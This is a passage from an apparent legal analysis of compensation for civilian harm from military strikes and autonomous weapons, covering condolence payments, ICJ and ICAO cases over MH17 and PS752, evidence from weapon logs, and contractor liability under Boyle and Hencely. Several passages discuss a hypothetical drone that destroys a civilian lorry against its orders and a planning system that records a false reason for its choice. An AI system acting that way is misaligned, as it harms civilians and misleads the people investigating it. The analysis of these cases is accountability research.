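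One explanation is that payments are harder to make where the army has no troops. Luke Hartig, a former White House counterterrorism official, told The Intercept that troops on the ground made it easier to assess damage and deliver money in places like Afghanistan. He did not fully accept the absence of troops as a reason for paying nothing elsewhere. If their absence is a real obstacle, autonomous weapons could make the problem more common, because they allow an army to attack places where it has no soldiers.

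### Kunduz and Kabul

Within about a week of the deaths of 42 people at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, the Pentagon announced that it would offer condolence payments. By the end of April 2016, it had paid more than 170 individuals and families $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury, and had approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

If 42 of the 170 payments were for deaths and the rest for injuries, the victims and their families received about $636,000, roughly a ninth of the sum for the building. The $6,000 paid for each death was a fiftieth of the $300,000 that the United States paid in 1996 for each wage earner killed on Iran Air flight 655. American investigators had found breaches of the law of armed conflict at Kunduz but no negligence in the shootdown, so the gap does not reflect how badly the forces behaved. One difference is that Iran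 had sued the United States, while Afghanistan had not.

The process went much worse in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, a day before the last American troops left Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had watched the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours and mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber. He worked for an American aid group, and the supposed explosives in his car were probably water containers.

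The Pentagon defended the strike, then admitted on 17 September that it was a mistake. In October it promised the family ex gratia payments and help with moving to the United States, but did not disclose the size of the payments. An Air Force review found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Some relatives have since moved to the United States. But the department reported only one ex gratia payment to anyone in 2021 and none in 2022, so 16 months after the strike it had probably paid little or none of the promised money. There is no public sign that it has paid the family since. The family in Kabul therefore seems to have received less from the Pentagon's public promise than the families in Kunduz received from a commander with local authority to pay.

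### The civilian harm programme since 2025

The Kabul strike and press investigations of earlier strikes led Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, to order a reform programme in 2022. The defence department set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help commands prevent, assess and respond to civilian harm, and issued a department-wide instruction in December 2023.

The instruction remains in force, but the department has dismissed or reassigned most of the people responsible for carrying it out. The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name, records that the centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The department also cut the programme's budgets for the next fiscal year and abandoned a platform meant to collect data on civilian harm across the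 military.

The effect on payments is hard to separate from earlier reluctance to pay. In its latest *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, the department accepts that three American air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It decided that an ex gratia payment would not be appropriate for any of them and gave no reasons. Cost does not explain the decision, since $3 million would have allowed about $7,600 for each of the 396 people.

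Nobody from the units involved interviewed witnesses or visited the sites, because the area was contested. The department's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, but the text below it reverses the two numbers, and a family's payment could depend on which version is right.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), members of Congress cited reports of at least 175 deaths. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), there was still no complete public list of the dead in July, which a government needs if it is to pay for each victim.

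There is no public sign that the United States has offered anything to the families affected by the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). But as of late November, the Pentagon had not released the results of its full investigation. Iran has demanded compensation for the families, according to News Central TV's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack*.

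In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The finding does not oblige the United States to pay compensation.

The families may have a legal claim to much more than a condolence payment. The school shared a block with buildings the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' navy used, as Just Security noted. But satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If planners could have checked those sources but did not, the United States probably violated its duty to take precautions. It would then owe full reparation,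 as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted.

Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. American forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, to help select and process targets in the opening attack. Maven helps people plan strikes and is not itself an autonomous weapon. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Semafor's sources blame people. Outsiders cannot settle this without the Pentagon's findings. Both explanations may be partly right, because people can rely too much on software that repeats their own old data.

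Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm. The Civilian Protection Center had started to build some. It designed a map layer for Maven with data about civilians, and its prototype AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate such data by 97% in one exercise, according to the Department of War. It is not publicly known whether planners had either tool when they selected the targets in Minab.

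Section 1213 is poorly suited to a case like Minab. If the condition on friendliness still applies, a commander would have to decide that the parents of dead Iranian schoolgirls were friendly to the United States during a war with Iran. The annual limit would also allow only token payments. At $150,000 for each victim, the lower Iran Air rate from 1996, compensation for 156 deaths would cost $23.4 million, nearly eight times the annual limit. If Iran sued or was about to, the two governments could negotiate a settlement as they did over the airliner, and the United States might again be able to pay from its Judgment Fund.

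### British and Dutch payments

British forces in Afghanistan also paid small sums, and ran a claims office in Helmand where Afghans could apply. According to figures the charity Action on Armed Violence published in 2021, Britain paid about £688,000 for 289 deaths between 2006 and 2013, an average of roughly £2,400. One family received about £4,200 after troops mistakenly shot four children.

The Netherlands funded community projects instead of paying victims' families after its air strike on Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. A Dutch F-16 hit an Islamic State bomb factory. Planners had identified the target correctly, but the explosives inside detonated with far more force than they had expected, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019. It later provided about €4 million for projects such as restoring the electricity supply, and some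 of the families have sued.

In September 2015 the coalition bombed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo, an Iraqi businessman, and his brother, mistaking the houses for an Islamic State site. The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The United States offered him $15,000, which he refused. After learning that Dutch aircraft had carried out the strike, he sought compensation from the Netherlands. In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry agreed to a voluntary payment, which press reports put at around €1 million.

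Razzo received perhaps 70 times the American offer for the same deaths, again without an admission of liability. He spoke English, had kept careful records, and had help from journalists and a lawyer. The families in Hawija had lost as much, but most had no comparable help.

### Are condolence payments better than nothing?

Supporters of condolence payments can point to Kunduz, where many families received money within seven months. None of them needed a lawyer or had to prove that a soldier broke a rule. The payments can also reach people who have no claim under the law of state responsibility, such as the family of a bystander killed in a lawful attack. A few thousand dollars may cover a funeral or an operation that cannot wait for a court case to end.

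The amounts paid have little relation to what people lose, and a family may get the money without learning why the attack happened. A commander in the army that caused the harm decides on the payment, and no independent body hears appeals. Pacholska noted that payment does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

Low sums would be easier to defend if the payments were fast and reliable, but a scheme that made one payment in three years cannot be defended as fast. A government could improve the scheme by publishing fixed rates, setting a deadline for answering families, and treating the money as an advance on any compensation it turns out to owe. Even with these changes, the army would still decide which deaths it had caused.

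### When a faulty weapon causes many small accidents

Large disasters such as Minab attract journalists and diplomats. A faulty autonomous weapon might kill one or two people at a time, in places that few outsiders visit. Any death that was noticed would look like an isolated mistake.

Armies already miss or reject many reports of civilian harm. According to The Intercept, the monitoring group Airwars estimated that the US-led coalition killed between 415 and 1,029 civilians in Syria in the first half of 2019, while the Pentagon acknowledged 21 deaths, or 2% to 5% of the estimate. Some of the reports behind the estimate may be wrong, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

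Suppose an army launches 2,000 autonomous drones, and their software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1% of attacks, or 20 times. If the army has a 5% chance of confirming each mistaken attack, it will confirm one on average. It has about a 74% chance of confirming at most one (0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹), so it will probably not see a pattern.

How the US military assesses reports of civilian harm could make this worse. According to the Department of War, a unit first tries to match a report with a known American operation, and may recommend going no further if it finds none. A drone that picks its target without a radio link may leave no record of where or when it struck. The family would then have to prove the place and time of the strike without military records.

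A study commissioned by the Civilian Protection Center concluded that large wars may require assessing overall harm instead of investigating each incident. This could be a good way to detect a software flaw. If the army checked a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 attacks and found two mistakes, it could estimate about 20 in total and ground the drones. But it would have identified the victims of only two attacks, and the other families would have no finding to support a request for payment.

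An army also has a reason not to investigate, because if it learned of the flaw, it would lose the defence of reasonable mistake. Lewis argues that the biggest risk is failing to check results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. In this example, failing to check would prolong the errors and leave the people who should receive money unidentified.

If the army kept images from all 2,000 drones, investigators could find those people more easily by running corrected software over the images to look for other civilian vehicles. They could not replay what thousands of soldiers saw in the same way. The drones would have to transmit or preserve the images before impact, which is difficult when an enemy is jamming the drones or when they destroy themselves in the attack. Without images, the army could still pay the affected towns collectively, as the Netherlands did in Hawija,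 but it would not know which families to pay.

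## Which international bodies could decide a claim, and what proof would they need?

For most accidents with autonomous weapons, no international court could decide a claim, because a court needs the consent of both states. The main exception is accidents involving airliners, since nearly every country has accepted a procedure for disputes about civil aviation. Even then, the claimant would have to prove a failure inside the weapon, and the other side may hold the weapon's records.

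### Who may claim

Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state counts as injured if another state breaches a duty owed to it individually, as when a drone hits its embassy. It also counts as injured if the duty was owed to a group of states that includes it and the breach specially affected that state. An injured state can claim full reparation for itself.

Article 48 gives other states a more limited claim when a duty protects a collective interest or is owed to the whole international community, as the basic rules of humanitarian law are. These states may demand that the conduct stop and that the victims receive reparation, but they may not claim reparation for themselves. In a civil war this may be the only claim one state can bring against another, because when a government's drone kills villagers who are its own nationals, no other state can bring a claim based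 on their nationality.

Zigane adds that such states may act outside court under Article 54, for instance by suspending exports of autonomous weapons and their parts. This overstates Article 54, which only preserves states' existing right to take lawful measures. The International Law Commission left open whether those measures include breaking a commitment to the wrongdoing state, but a state that has made no commitment to sell the weapons can stop selling them either way.

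Most claims for dead or injured people reach the international level through diplomatic protection, in which a government takes up its national's claim as its own. The person must normally have been its national at the time of the injury and when the government presents the claim. The person must also have tried the courts of the state that caused the harm, unless those courts offer no real prospect of redress. A government can claim for a dual national against the person's other country only if its own nationality is predominant.

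These rules leave many people out. Of the 176 people who died when Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, 81 were Iranian, 57 Canadian, 13 Afghan, 11 Ukrainian, 10 Swedish and four British, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). Iran has told the ICJ that most of the dead were Iranian. The counts probably differ because many victims had two nationalities, which Iran does not recognise. No foreign government can use diplomatic protection for the victims who were only Iranian.

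### Why consent decides most cases

States can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by making a general declaration, or by joining a treaty that refers disputes to the Court. Well under half of the UN's members have made a general declaration, and Russia, the United States, China and Israel have none in force. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I do not refer disputes to the Court. The treaties that do, such as the Genocide Convention, mostly concern deliberate wrongs, so they rarely cover an accident.

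Article 48 does not solve this problem. The ICJ held in 1995, in a case Portugal brought over East Timor, that a duty owed to all states does not give it jurisdiction over a state that has not consented.

Claimants therefore look for a treaty that might cover the incident, and may lose because it does not. In 2017 Ukraine sued Russia at the ICJ under a treaty against financing terrorism, partly over the shootdown of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The Court held in 2024 that the treaty covers money and similar assets but not the supply of weapons, so it did not decide who was responsible for the missile.

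Human rights courts are different because victims can bring claims themselves. But the European Court of Human Rights can only consider Russian conduct up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The families of the three people killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are too late. Families from the school in Minab cannot use that court against the United States, which has never been a party, and Iran could take their case to the ICJ only if it found a basis for American consent. (A separate claims body for Ukraine may help some Ukrainian families.)

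The Chicago Convention is unusual in having both 193 parties and a compulsory procedure for disputes. Under Article 84, any state involved in a disagreement about the Convention can bring it to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) if negotiation fails, and either side can appeal to the ICJ. If an autonomous air defense battery hits an airliner, the passengers' governments can therefore bring a claim to the Council, but if an autonomous weapon hits a bus, there may be no international body that can hear a claim from the victims' government.

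The same procedure might cover some stray drones. Article 3 of the Convention forbids state aircraft, including military ones, from flying over another country without permission. A country could try to bring an incursion by an autonomous drone before the Council, though the other side might argue that a drone built to crash into its target is a missile, not an aircraft.

### MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk mobile surface-to-air missile system shot down flight MH17 over part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people on board. The Netherlands and Australia brought a claim to the ICAO Council in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations under international air law (ICAO, 2025), and it adopted a reasoned decision on 30 June.

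According to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025), the two governments asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them over reparation. Russia instead appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, arguing in part that the Convention does not apply in armed conflict.

The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Russia's foreign ministry said then that the appeal rested on nine grounds and had reached the merits stage, and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ. The ministry is right about the freeze, because Article 86 of the Chicago Convention suspends a decision of this kind during an appeal. A state that loses before the Council can therefore delay the consequences for years. If it also loses the appeal and still does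 not comply, the penalty under the Convention is the loss of its votes in ICAO.

Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, notes that the MH17 decision was the Council's first on the merits of any dispute, so the ICJ has never reviewed one. Foysal expects the Court to re-examine both law and fact, but thinks it should give some weight to the Council's assessment of the evidence, because otherwise the first stage would be a mere "warm-up exercise". That seems too generous to a council of government representatives, especially since Russia is challenging the evidence the Council relied on. Dutch authorities led the investigations, and the Netherlands is one of the claimants.

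The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 9 July 2025. It had jurisdiction because Russia was still a party to the Convention in 2014 and controlled the area through the separatists. The judges thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but they did not have to determine exactly why it fired. They found that Russia had violated the right to life because it had not taken measures to ensure that targets were accurately identified. They also did not need to identify who launched the missile, since Russia was responsible for both its own troops and the separatists.

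This reasoning would help a claimant in a case over an autonomous weapon. The claimant might not have to prove whether the software misread a radar signal or pursued the wrong aim, if the state's precautions were inadequate under either explanation. The reasoning would help much less against a state that could show it had tested the weapon carefully.

Nothing public indicates that Russia has paid any of the families. The European Court left compensation for a later ruling, and under a 2022 law, Russia does not carry out the Court's recent judgments. In October 2026, lawyers were still debating how other states could collectively enforce the Court's awards against Russia, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026). A Dutch criminal court ordered three men it convicted in 2022 to pay the relatives more than €16 million, but Russia is not liable for that debt.

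### PS752

For three days in January 2020, Iran denied shooting down flight PS752, then admitted it. Iranian investigators later said that the crew of a mobile missile unit had moved it and failed to realign its radar, leaving it 107 degrees off. The airliner was flying north-west, away from Tehran, but the radar showed it flying north-east, towards the city. The operator mistook the plane for a threat, and the unit fired without permission.

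The radar error would be hard to classify if the weapon had been autonomous. If nothing had broken and the software had processed the data as designed, the shootdown would be a misidentification that began with a human mistake in setting up the weapon. Investigators would need the unit's alignment records as well as its log, because a log containing only the target's apparent course would make the decision to fire look more reasonable than it was.

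In December 2020 Iran's government set aside $150,000 for each victim, the same sum the United States had paid in 1996 for each non-earner killed on Iran Air flight 655. Iran said in January 2022 that it had begun to pay. Many families refused the money because they wanted the truth and a trial first.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have since brought two sets of proceedings. In one, they sued Iran at the ICJ in July 2023 under the 1971 Montreal Convention. They submitted their full written case in October 2024 (ICJ, 2025), and Iran objected to the Court's jurisdiction on 16 January 2025 (ICJ, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020*, 2025). The Montreal Convention makes it an offence to destroy an aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally", so Iran can argue that a crew which thought it was firing at a hostile target did not commit the offence. A state could make the same argument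 after almost any accident with an autonomous weapon.

In January 2024 the four states also went to the ICAO Council, where they do not have to prove such an offence. According to Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran objected that the four had never negotiated in good faith, because they wanted Iran to admit a breach first, and that Britain had not proved that any of its nationals were on board. On 17 March 2025, the Council rejected both objections in a single secret ballot, by 21 votes to 4 with 8 abstentions. Iran says the Council asked no questions and did not deliberate.

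The text the Council voted on allowed Britain to claim as a party to the Convention concerned in the disagreement. The certified copy that Iran received in April instead described Britain as "specially affected", wording close to that of Article 42. The change matters because a specially affected state can seek reparation for itself, while a state relying only on a shared interest cannot. The second wording is easy to defend if four Britons died, but Iran can fairly complain that the reason was changed after the vote.

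Brazil dissented over the negotiations, arguing that they aren't genuine if one side must first accept responsibility. Governments that want to keep the Article 84 route open after an accident would be wise to offer talks without that condition.

Iran appealed to the ICJ on 17 April 2025, and the four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026, as Interfax-Ukraine reported. By then, more than six years after the shootdown, the proceedings were still about jurisdiction.

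The families have had one success outside court. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the safety investigation, even if its own forces shot the plane down. Radio Farda (2026) reported in May that, according to the victims' families, the annex will be amended after six and a half years of lobbying. A more independent investigation would be especially valuable after an autonomous shootdown, because much of the evidence would be in military computers.

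### What Corfu Channel allows a court to infer

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949, in its first judgment on the merits of a case, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

The Court held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, or shift the burden of proof. But such control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct evidence, so the victim may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided that the conclusion leaves "no room for reasonable doubt". The mines had been laid recently, and Albania watched that coast closely. Naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, whom the Court had appointed as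 experts, visited the site and concluded that Albanian lookouts should have noticed anyone laying the mines.

In a claim over an autonomous weapon, the claimant would argue by analogy that the deploying state has exclusive control of the software and its records. The analogy is good, but a court still couldn't presume a breach just because the weapon is opaque, so the claimant would need outside evidence that suggests one. If the same model of drone had hit three buses in a month and the army had kept flying it unchanged, a court could infer that the army knew of the fault. A single unexplained strike would be much weaker evidence of that.

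The MH17 investigators got many such facts from intercepted phone calls, photographs of the launcher on the road, and fragments of the missile. An autonomous launcher would still need transport and its missile would still leave fragments, but there may be no crew whose calls about the strike could be intercepted.

### Secret, lost and unintelligible logs

Some states will have the log and refuse to hand it over. The ICJ's Statute lets it ask for documents, but if a state refuses, the Court can only formally note the refusal. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from this. In 2007 the Court also declined to make Serbia produce uncensored defence records that Bosnia wanted for its genocide case. The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to hold a government's failure to provide evidence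 against it, particularly when only the authorities know what happened.

A weapon may also destroy its log when it explodes. The state then has no record of the final seconds to withhold, but it should still have the software version, target profile, mission file, and test and maintenance records. Experts could run the same software on a reconstruction of the scene, much as the naval officers in 1948 and 1949 tested what an Albanian lookout could have seen.

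The victim state can also have exclusive control of the evidence, because one-way drones come down on its territory. Ukrainian experts recovered images and code from the Molniyas because the data was unencrypted. Armies will probably encrypt such data in future. If a state then refused to supply the decryption key, its refusal would support a stronger inference against it than a general plea of secrecy would, because the claimant could show that a specific record existed.

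Disclosing a complete log is not enough if nobody can understand it. A neural network's output depends on millions or billions of numbers, and reading them does not explain why the program mistook a bus for a lorry. A court may not need that explanation, because experts could run the saved image and altered versions of it through the program and measure how often it makes the same mistake. If it fails on a large share of ordinary buses, the claimant has good evidence of inadequate testing. A state that argues its software is too opaque to explain would also be admitting that it deployed a weapon it could not explain.

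### Which records would separate the four causes?

Investigators would have to compare three things: what was actually there, what the system recorded about it, and what the system then did.

| Cause | Most useful records | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Specification, fault codes, maintenance history, software version | The system departs from its specification, such as by ignoring a no-strike zone |
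| Misidentification | Sensor images, target labels, confidence scores, target profile | The system labels a bus as a military lorry and then behaves as designed |
| Misaligned behaviour | The same records, plus orders, training aims and the planner's choice of action | The system correctly labels a lorry as civilian but destroys it to block a bridge |
| Hostile interference | Navigation signals, radio recordings, access logs for the control link | The system's position jumps, or somebody without authority sends commands |

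In typical cases, an image and a label are enough to distinguish misidentification from misaligned behaviour. Interference is harder to identify, because a drone deceived by an enemy may record false data as if it were true. Records from nearby equipment, such as a second drone or a ground receiver, could show whether the signals the drone received were wrong.

These records would not always be enough to tell the causes apart. Misaligned behaviour is the hardest to identify because a system that plans its own actions may record a reason that did not drive its choice. Repeating the scenario in tests would provide better evidence than the system's own account.

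### Proposals for logs and authorisation records

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would set out the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had identified who was responsible and assessed proportionality. Members of the body could question the technical reviewers in closed session, on the theory that it is easier to write a false report than to keep up a false story under questioning. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this theory for classified oversight.

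According to an analysis of six democracies, the main legal obstacle is that laws giving parliamentary committees access to secrets often bar them from examining current operations. At most one of the six systems, the American intelligence committees, could receive such a notice now. The analysis suggests building on a Canadian law that lets a minister block a review of an ongoing operation only by giving reasons, and only until the operation ends.

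If states extended this idea to physical weapons, it would help foreign claimants indirectly. The notice would go to the state's own legislature, not to a court, but it would record what officials expected before anything went wrong, and someone outside the executive would hold a copy. It would be good evidence of whether the people who authorised a weapon had considered the risk to nearby buses, but not of what the weapon's sensors detected. The proposal also exempts purely defensive tools. An equivalent exemption for physical weapons would leave out air defence batteries, which are the most likely to hit an airliner.

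*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI system, including autonomous weapons, and tying each to an identified legal person. Machine-readable legal terms would govern what the system may do, and software would check its actions against those terms as it acts and keep records. These records could be much better evidence than a notice to parliament, because they would cover individual actions. Identifying a responsible person matters less here, because an army's launch is the state's act whichever officer was in charge. A drone without a radio link would have to carry the terms and the records on board, where an explosion could destroy them. The paper lists defence use among the limits of its design.

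Neither proposal addresses tampering in a way that would satisfy a hostile state. One fairly easy addition would be for an army to give a neutral body a cryptographic hash of each mission file and log as soon as it had them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. The army would reveal nothing about the contents, but it could not replace the file later without detection.

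### Will states disclose military software?

The usual objection is that no state will show an adversary how its weapons work, which is true of the most sensitive material. An enemy who learned a drone's confidence threshold could design decoys to exceed it, or paint vehicles to stay below it. Malik and colleagues reply that their notice would omit the underlying evidence and that closed sessions, including at the ICJ, already handle secrets. This reply works for a legislature but is less persuasive for the ICJ, because the Court has no developed procedure for using evidence that one party cannot see.

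A claimant rarely needs the source code. One image from the drone's camera, the label and score the program gave it, and the time and place would often be enough to establish the kind of error. If the score is too sensitive to disclose, independent experts could inspect it and report only whether the weapon followed its settings and whether those settings were reasonable. The state would have to trust the experts, which is more likely in a dispute between states with good relations than in one between Russia and Ukraine.

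When disclosure suits them, states also reveal more than the objection assumes. The US Navy published detailed Aegis recordings after Iran Air 655, and Iran described its own radar error. Both accounts supported an explanation of human error. If disclosure is voluntary, the public will therefore disproportionately see logs that help the state.

If states had a binding duty to keep and disclose a minimum record, a court could infer more from a refusal to disclose it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state is equally likely to have broken the law or not, and that states now withhold logs in 95% of cases where they broke it and 85% where they did not. A refusal then raises the probability of a breach only from 50% to about 53% (95 divided by 180). If a disclosure rule reduced withholding by law-abiding states to 10% of cases, while states that broke the law still withheld logs in 95%,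 a refusal would raise the probability to about 90% (95 divided by 105). That would still fall short of the *Corfu Channel* standard by itself, but the refusal could be enough when combined with wreckage or a pattern of similar strikes.

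## Can victims sue the state or the manufacturer in a national court?

Victims can sue in a national court, but they usually lose. American law bars suits against the government over combat, and courts have extended much of that protection to the companies that make its weapons. Most countries' courts will not hear a claim against a foreign state for what its forces did in war. Victims therefore usually have to sue in the courts of the state that carried out the attack, where results vary. German judges have rejected such claims, while Dutch judges have upheld one and are still considering another.

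### The lawsuit over Aegis

Relatives of some of the people killed on Iran Air flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build Aegis, the combat system on the cruiser *Vincennes*. They argued that the crew had been negligent and that design defects in Aegis had contributed to the misidentification of the airliner. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit dismissed both claims without deciding whether anyone had been negligent. Relatives of four passengers had already lost *Nejad v. United States*, a federal district court case against the government and 12 defence contractors.

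The defendants in *Koohi* first argued that judges should not rule on military decisions. The court disagreed, partly because the families wanted only money, which would not interfere with how the Navy operated. Other American judges have been less willing to hear such cases. In 2010 an appeals court in Washington refused to hear a claim from the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory destroyed by American missiles in 1998, because it considered the justification for the strike a political question.

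The families lost because the United States is immune from suit unless Congress consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 generally allows negligence claims but excludes those arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The Ninth Circuit held that this exception did not require a declared war, and gave three reasons for the exception. First, Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops too cautious. Second, war harms countless innocent people, so it would be strange to compensate only the few harmed by negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members for trying to protect their own lives.

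The first and last of these reasons are weaker for an autonomous weapon. The people who set its confidence threshold may do so in an office years before the attack, and making them more cautious could be good. But the exception covers combat however badly the military conducts it, and the court said it did not matter whether missiles were "smart" or dumb. The exception would almost certainly cover an autonomous battery that shot down an airliner during a conflict. The Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so the families in Minab could not use it even if the strike had not been combat.

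The companies that made Aegis had no immunity of their own, but the court still barred the families from suing them. It reasoned that in wartime the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people it directs force against in an authorised action, and that allowing the suit would have created the duty Congress meant to exclude.

On this reasoning, the maker of a defective classifier might owe nothing to the passengers of an airliner that the software mistook for a bomber, even if the flaw would have been cheap to fix. The protection is less certain when a drone malfunctions and falls on a house, because nobody directed force at the people inside. It is also doubtful for misaligned behaviour. The drone that destroyed a civilian lorry to block a bridge attacked a target that its orders prohibited, so its maker could hardly claim that the attack was authorised.

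### The three conditions in *Boyle*

The general American rule on defective military equipment comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned in the cockpit. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

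By five votes to four, the Court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court sent the case back for a decision on whether the evidence met this test. It recognised the defence because choosing a design can involve a policy judgement, such as how much safety to give up for combat performance, and claimants cannot sue the government over such judgements. The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official actually considered the disputed feature.

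The U.S. Supreme Court gave two examples of claims that the defence would not normally block. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. If the government orders a standard helicopter by model number, the maker can still be liable for a hatch that happens to open outwards. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, feared that approval might mean "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it.

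### Can a state specify what a model learns?

Drawings can show which way a hatch opens but not how a trained model tells a bomber from an airliner. The air force can instead specify the result it wants, for example that the model must flag 99% of hostile aircraft and no more than 0.1% of civil ones. The developer then trains a model until it passes the tests. As with the order for an air conditioner, the buyer specifies performance and leaves the method to the supplier.

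The developer should not be able to rely on officials' approval of the finished model, though it might argue that nothing could be more precise than a file that fixes every number in the model. Officials who approve a billion numbers have not considered a flaw that nobody knows about, and their approval is closer to buying a helicopter by model number.

The defence is much stronger if officials knowingly accepted the risk that caused the harm. Suppose they knew that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of civil aircraft and decided that a lower rate would let too many attackers through. A family that sued over one of those errors would be challenging the government's own trade-off, so *Boyle* would tend to protect the manufacturer from liability for misidentifications within the approved error rate.

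The defence would offer less protection after a malfunction, because a malfunctioning system departs from its specification and so fails the second condition. Misaligned behaviour is usually outside the defence too. If the specification told the drone to attack only military vehicles, the drone did not conform to it, and if the specification was silent, no official approved what the drone did. The maker would have a stronger defence if the army itself had insisted on rewarding the software for every hour a bridge stayed closed.

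The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that does little testing may have few dangers to disclose. Frequent updates, however, make it harder for the company to show that officials approved the weapon's behaviour, because approval of one version does not necessarily cover the next. No court appears to have applied *Boyle* to a weapon's learned behaviour.

### The 2026 ruling on contractors

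In November 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor blew himself up at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, but the lower courts dismissed the case because the claim arose from combat.

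The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that result by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the combat exception does not itself apply to contractors, and that *Boyle* protects a company only when the government directed it to do the very thing the claimant complains about.

This weakens the part of *Koohi* that relied on the same exception to protect the makers of Aegis. The justices did not mention *Koohi*, and a manufacturer could argue that supervising workers on a base is very different from aiming at a suspected enemy. That argument should succeed when the claim is in substance a challenge to the military's decision to fire. But a hidden flaw in targeting software is not a military decision if no official knew of it. After a similar shootdown today, the families might have a better case against the software's developer than in 1992, but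 the government would still be immune.

A court could still dismiss the case to protect state secrets. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Some of their families sued companies involved with the ship's Phalanx gun, which had not engaged the missiles. Two federal appeals courts dismissed claims in 1991 and 1992 because the parties could not argue them without using state secrets. In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito also warned that a trial might require commanders to testify and that the court might have to apply Afghan law. An Iranian or Iraqi family suing an American software company could face the same uncertainty about which country's law defines a defect.

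### Suing a foreign state at home

State immunity normally prevents people harmed by a foreign state's drone from suing that state in their own country's courts. Italian courts made an exception for victims of Nazi crimes, including Italians whom Germany had deported for forced labour. In 2012 the ICJ held by 12 votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. The Court found that a state keeps its immunity for what its armed forces do on another state's territory during an armed conflict, even if they commit grave crimes. If immunity covers grave crimes, it presumably also covers accidents caused by software errors.

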